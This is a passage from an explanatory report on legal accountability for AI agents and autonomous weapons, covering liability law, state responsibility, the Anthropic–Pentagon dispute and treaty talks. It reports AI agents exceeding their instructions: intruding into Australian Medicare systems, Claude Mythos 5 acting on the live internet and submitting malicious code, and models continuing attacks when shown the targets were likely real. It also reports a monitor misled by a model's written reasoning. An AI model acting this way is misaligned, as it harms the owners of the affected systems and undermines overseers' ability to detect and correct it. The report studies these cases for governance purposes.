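The cyclist's best claim is probably against the manufacturer. Under the directive, a court judging whether the robot was defective must take into account the security requirements that apply to it. If the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. The cyclist can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court must again presume a defect. The directive does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the cyclist even if the hacker and the police contributed to the harm, and this flaw was there when the manufacturer sold the robot.

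The cyclist could also sue the police for not installing the fix. National law governs that claim, and some countries protect public bodies from lawsuits more than others.

The cyclist would have much the same claim against the manufacturer if nobody had hacked the robot and its own software had mistaken the cyclist for a fleeing suspect. The cyclist would not have to find out which engineer or officer was to blame, so product liability closes much of the responsibility gap for physical injuries. It would not help a family whose benefits an AI agent wrongly stopped, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

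The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that a company develops or modifies exclusively for defence or national security. It would still cover an ordinary humanoid that a police force buys, but not a version built only for an army. The EU's AI Act also excludes purely military systems, so an armed humanoid can fall outside both sets of preventive rules. The Product Liability Directive has no defence exclusion, so a bystander could in principle sue the maker of a military robot, though getting classified test results into court would be much harder.

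Neither law would have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner. The 24-hour rule covers flaws in the manufacturer's own product, but the agent exploited a flaw in the Australian server. Australia's review recommended considering a requirement to report such incidents within a set time, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

### When a state's agent exceeds its orders

In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of international lawyers invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia set out how they believed existing law applies to states' cyber operations. The manual isn't binding, but government lawyers often use it as a starting point.

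A state is responsible for the cyber operations of its own organs, such as its army and ministries. Suppose a military unit tells an AI agent to map the computers that control a neighbouring country's power grid, and the agent shuts down a substation. The unit chose to run the agent, so the blackout was part of the unit's operation. States are responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders, and it would be strange if they could avoid responsibility by using software that exceeded its instructions.

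Intent matters more in deciding which rule the state broke. International law forbids states from coercing each other in matters such as elections or foreign policy, and an accidental blackout is hard to describe as coercion. The neighbour could argue instead that the blackout violated its sovereignty. Most of the manual's experts would probably have agreed, but Britain denies that a separate rule on sovereignty exists for cyber operations.

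On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In an October report, it said that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project, without causing harm. The institute is part of a government department, so Britain would have been responsible if the model's actions had broken the country's obligations to another state, but they probably did not because they caused so little harm.

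Contractors make attribution less certain. A state is responsible for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If a contractor's AI agent goes far beyond the instructions, the state can argue that those actions were not its own. This gives governments a reason to hire contractors for their riskiest operations. A government could remove that incentive by accepting responsibility for every agent it pays someone to run.

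Purely private agents come under a different rule, *due diligence*. According to the manual, a state must take feasible steps to stop its territory from being used for cyber operations that seriously harm another state's rights, once it knows or should know about them. The Medicare breach would not meet this test, because the harm was minor and there is no sign that the US government knew of it at the time. If American officials had known that an OpenAI agent was shutting down Australian hospitals and had done nothing, Australia would have had a strong complaint. Even then, some governments doubt that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace.

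A government could also order an attack and then blame a rogue AI agent. The excuse would not free it from responsibility for its own forces, but it might persuade the victim not to retaliate. If an agent really had gone rogue, the victim might not believe the government. Outsiders would need records they could check to tell the two cases apart.

### Proving what an agent did

To reconstruct an agent's decision, a court would want its instructions, the exact model version, everything its tools returned and a log of its actions. Even a company that keeps these records may struggle to find the right ones. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the January intrusion. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and had Claude review those. This was probably the only practical way to read so many, but it meant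 that a Claude model was examining evidence about other Claude models.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what it believes than it seems. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed they were in a simulation, basing this largely on the models' own written statements. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong. Its researchers had changed the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the original transcript. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. One of the company's automated monitors also accepted the written reasoning that the setting was simulated, and would have missed the intrusion.

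Running a model again cannot establish what happened the first time, since it may act differently on each run. The internal research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns. Reruns are better evidence of what a developer could have foreseen. In a simulated copy of its task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A developer who had seen such figures before a test would find it hard to call an intrusion unforeseeable. But a court can order reruns only if somebody has kept the old model, so a ministry should require its supplier to keep every version the ministry has used.

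When an AI agent acting for a state harms someone, the ministry that the victim wants to sue usually holds the logs. English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This hurt the postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted, because the Post Office controlled most of the evidence about its software's faults. Presuming that an agent's logs are reliable would give the state a similar advantage.

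Technology can help detect tampering with logs. Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing one entry alters every later fingerprint. If the ministry gives the latest fingerprint to an audit office each night, it cannot secretly rewrite the earlier records. The fingerprint does not reveal the records' contents, so an army could use the same method for classified operations. However, the method could not prove that the system had recorded everything.

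Guidance from ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, already advises organisations to log what agents do, make their actions reviewable and, where necessary, reversible, and keep a way to halt them. A citizen who wants to see a ministry's logs needs the law to require logging and set a minimum period for keeping the logs.

### Does the law need replacing?

Pavan Duggal has long argued that India's Information Technology Act is out of date and that the country needs dedicated laws on AI and cyber security. The Act became law in 2000, more than two decades before AI agents came into wide use. But in November 2025, an Indian government committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran concluded in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not yet need a separate AI law. The committee did want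 a national database of AI incidents and a review of gaps in the current rules.

The Indian Act supports both sides. Section 66 makes it a crime to break into a computer "dishonestly or fraudulently", which would be very hard to prove against someone whose agent broke in without being told to. Section 43 lets the victim claim compensation for access without permission and does not mention dishonesty. A lawyer could therefore try to recover a bank's losses under the old law, but a court would first have to accept that the person running the agent had accessed the bank's computers.

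Australia's government also preferred existing law until recently. In April 2026 it said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks (Australian Government, 2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, had observed that Australia still treated its Criminal Code of 1995 as up to date for generative AI. The code covers fraud committed with AI quite well, because the fraudsters intend it. But it did not lead to a prosecution over the Medicare breach, and by November the government was planning new legislation.

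*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, suggests a less drastic change. The law would judge AI by objective standards, such as whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care, instead of looking for intentions in the software. Australia's proposed offence takes a similar approach. This approach would change only the offences that depend on what somebody meant to do, without requiring a new legal code for AI.

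New laws can also exempt the state. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as national security and public order. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, has criticised this power. A dedicated AI law with the same exemption might hold a company responsible for its AI agent but leave citizens with no claim against a ministry that used the same agent. The scope of the exemptions may matter more to Duggal's aim of protecting human rights than whether the rules are in a new Act or an old one.

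## Who sets the limits on military AI?

AI laws usually exempt military uses, as the EU's AI Act does. The limits on military AI therefore come mainly from defence ministries' own policies, suppliers' contract terms, and the law of war. A minister can change a policy quickly, while a treaty takes years and needs the consent of the countries it would restrict.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is best known for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", but most of its practical effect comes from its procedures.

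If a company wants to sell the US Army a drone that searches for enemy soldiers by itself, three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project before formal development begins. A similar group must approve the drone before soldiers use it. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The drone must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work.

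Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon, and it does not define "appropriate". Officials could decide that the appropriate level of judgement for this drone is a single decision to launch it over a particular wood. This flexibility is sensible because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town call for different amounts of human involvement, but the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the department that wants the weapon.

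On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A law from December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress, but not the public, about any change within 30 days. Tan argues that the directive's definitions need updating, not an overhaul. The law firm Crowell warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the new version could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

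The directive may soon apply to many more weapons. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Congress could set a limit that no defence secretary can change. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such rules bind the Pentagon only if both houses pass the bill and the president signs it.

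### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its main purpose is to get the best commercial models into use faster. It also revokes a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 and the accompanying guidance, which appears to include the 2024 framework with its ban on removing humans from nuclear launch decisions. NSPM-11 does not mention the separate promise on nuclear control that the United States made with Britain and France in 2022.

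NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain accountable for following the rules. But like most presidential memoranda, it gives nobody the right to enforce it in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as lip service.

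The provision that affects suppliers most requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can make exceptions for up to a year.

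An army shouldn't rely on a targeting system that its maker could switch off during a battle, but a contract term can forbid a use without stopping the software from running. NSPM-11 does not explicitly mention such terms, but Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reads it as ordering agencies to drop any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told him that it undoubtedly came from the government's dispute with Anthropic.

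### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove the remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed account of the negotiations.

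Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy phone location records lawfully, and AI could combine millions of them to show where each person worships, sleeps and protests. He objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and mistakes could be grave. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

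The government argued that elected leaders should decide, within the law, how the armed forces use AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. On this view, Congress and the courts already set limits on surveillance and war, and a supplier that adds its own is making public policy without a mandate. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

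Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, added practical concerns. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and said publicly that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, not private companies.

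Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another company, but they disagreed about what else it could do to a supplier that refused its terms. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

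The Pentagon typically gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time as the ban. One company's limits have little effect on what an army does if a competitor will sell it a similar model without them. If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, those limits would work much like a law, which strengthens the government's argument that companies should not set them.

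### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
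| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system or otherwise subvert it | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, among other things |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

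In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in one four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

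Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product, and the day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

In April, the appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

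Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September opinion at length. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so it did not matter whether Anthropic had "noble intentions". The majority also gave little weight to the company's lack of a remote off switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever.

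Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and deception, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The difference between the laws explains much of the conflict, and the appeals majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But that difference does not explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went far beyond military software and came with angry public attacks on the company. The appeals court was reviewing a more limited decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply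 chain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

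Neither court decided whether Claude is fit to control weapons, or whether the Pentagon may use any AI model to do so. While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and insist on "any lawful use" from other suppliers. Those suppliers' contracts will then set no limits beyond the law, so the content of the revised directive will matter even more.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

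The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Members agreed in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

Many governments wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to start treaty negotiations. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution in October and took this as evidence of broad support for controls. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support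 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The proposal became weaker over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a protocol became a "framework protocol" and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the last night, delegates were looking at a text that would have let them "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

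The final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states that want one will have to pursue it elsewhere. The mandate has changed little. Since 2023 the experts had worked on "elements of an instrument", and they can now draft a whole one.

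The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Afterwards, the ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate.

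Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the talks to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty text. States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. The treaty could then go ahead without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

### Which weapons would a treaty ban?

Most supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's version, which it has proposed since 2021, would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, require human supervision, and generally keep them away from civilians.

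| System | Result under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles | Allowed, with a person supervising |
| A drone that searches a wood for soldiers | Banned, because it targets people |
| A drone that looks for propane tanks in an inhabited city | Not allowed there, because civilians are present |
| A weapon that keeps learning after launch, in ways nobody can predict | Banned |
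| Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve | Not covered |

The ban on targeting people is the most ambitious part of the proposal. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's legal blog in December, renewed the case for it. China has proposed a much narrower ban, covering only weapons that combine several features, including being impossible to stop once they start and learning by themselves. Very few weapons that an army would want to buy fit that description, so the ban would have little effect.

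Limits on area and time matter because a drone that searches a larger area, or searches for longer, meets more civilian vehicles that it could mistake for targets. Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every ten minutes, and the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If it searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will meet about one civilian vehicle, and the chance of a wrongful attack is about 0.1 per cent. If a drone with the same software searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, it could meet 1,200 civilian vehicles, and the chance rises to about 70 per cent unless it finds a real target first.

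### Could meaningful human control become a legal standard?

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase is attractive partly because governments can agree with it while disagreeing about what it requires, but a court or a commander would need a more precise definition.

American officials have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". A pilot who fires a self-steering missile uses judgment in deciding to fire but can't control the missile afterwards, so a strict requirement for control would make many weapons that armies already use unlawful. But if "judgment" is read loosely, a general who sends a drone to search half a province for a day might comply. Drafts in the Geneva talks have combined the two words as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves whoever interprets "context-appropriate" to settle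 the disagreement.

A more useful standard would be based on what a particular person knew and could do. The officer who activates a weapon should know what kinds of object it will attack. The weapon should search a small enough area, for a short enough time, that the officer can find out what else is there. The officer should also be able to stop the weapon or, if the radio link may fail, set it to stop by itself. Investigators could check much of this afterwards from the weapon's settings and the intelligence the officer had seen, without deciding how "autonomous" the weapon was.

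### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The campaign group took its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

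The review of a rifle can be short because the rifle will behave the same way for decades. A reviewer of an autonomous drone needs to know how often it confuses an ambulance with an army truck, including in snow, at dusk and when the enemy uses decoys. The reviewer might approve the drone only for certain places and targets, and the army then has to turn those conditions into orders and software settings.

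It is also unclear when an updated weapon becomes a new one. If engineers retrain a drone to recognise fuel tanks as well as radars, its body and explosive stay the same, but it can now attack another type of target. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever an update adds a type of target or significantly changes the error rate. Reviewing every minor update would be impractical in a war like the one in Ukraine, where both sides change their software constantly.

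Reviews are also largely secret. No international body checks them, states don't have to publish the results, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. A treaty could require states to share their methods, if not their findings. This would help countries with few experts and might be acceptable even to governments that oppose a ban.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia is right that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and a new treaty would hardly have strengthened the case against the people who sent a drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Opponents also worry that a special treaty could imply gaps in the current rules, or that its definitions would soon be out of date.

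The existing rules are very general and do not say how large an area a drone may search or how long before an attack the last human check may take place. Two honest commanders could reach very different answers. Specific rules would make violations easier to recognise and give a commander's lawyer a more definite rule to cite.

Soldiers are normally lawful targets, so existing law probably allowed the drones in the attack near Bakhmut to kill them unless they were wounded or surrendering. People who think a machine should never choose which person to kill will find that law inadequate even if every army obeys it, while those who object only to the deaths of civilians and surrendering soldiers may be satisfied with better enforcement. Much of the disagreement in Geneva is between these two positions, and more evidence about error rates would not resolve it.

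States have added a specific ban to the general rules before. In 1995, they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though the law of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. No army has openly fielded such a laser since. However, armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they have a strong reason to want drones that keep working under jamming.

### Can anyone verify a limit on software?

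Inspectors can count missile silos, including from satellite photographs, but they could not tell from the outside whether a drone needs its pilot's approval to attack. Even if they examined its software, the army could install a different version the next day. Armies would also be reluctant to show the software to foreigners, who might learn how to deceive it.

Checking particular attacks may be more practical. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a digital fingerprint of it. If another country later alleged that no human had approved the attack, the army could open that one record. But an army could fake an approval at the time of the attack. A ministry could use a similar method for an AI agent's logs.

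Investigators can examine wreckage without the attacker's cooperation, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Armies will probably encrypt or destroy the evidence in it more carefully in future. The absence of a radio link will be harder to hide, but it does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because a pilot may have chosen it before launch.

Weak verification makes cheating easier but does not make a treaty useless. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, but most other members seem to have complied. A limit on autonomous weapons would probably work best against regular, large-scale use, which leaves evidence such as wrecks, witnesses and purchase orders. It would probably be least effective against a secret capability that an army keeps for a major war.

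### Would limits bind only those who obey?

If Ukraine gave up drones that work without a radio link and Russia did not, Ukraine would lose more soldiers and territory. This is the hardest objection for supporters of a treaty to answer, and the history of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines supports it. More than 160 states joined the ban, but Russia and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack.

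The same treaty also shows that a ban can reduce harm even if the great powers don't join. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, most of the legal trade stopped, and for decades far fewer civilians died. Treaties can also influence companies and banks in countries that never signed. But this is less promising for autonomous drones, because they can run on cheap commercial computers.

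Some limits also put an army at a greater disadvantage than others. An army gives up little by setting a drone to shut down after 20 minutes or by reviewing its software before use. It may even benefit, since a weapon that its own commander can't predict may attack friendly forces, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003. An army would give up much more by accepting a ban on autonomous attacks on soldiers in a war where both sides are short of infantry and jam each other's drones. States could therefore start with limits that make military sense even when the enemy ignores them, and accept limits that would put them at a greater disadvantage only if their rivals do the same.

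### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks both address autonomous weapons. Maven and Lavender don't count as autonomous weapons as long as an officer approves each strike, so a treaty on such weapons would not have applied to the bombing of the school in Minab. Such software has shaped thousands of strikes, while drones that chose their own targets have so far caused few confirmed or probable deaths.

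A strict treaty could even encourage delegation in practice. An army that wanted to keep a banned system could add an officer who presses "approve" every few seconds and call the system decision support. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define meaningful approval, including how much time the officer has and what evidence the officer sees besides the recommendation.

Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as a "means or method of warfare" that states must review under Article 36. A state could settle the question for its own forces, without a treaty, by reviewing any software that influences whom they attack. It would not have to give up a weapon that its enemies keep. The UN General Assembly has started a broader discussion of military AI that can include decision-support systems, but it has produced no binding rules.
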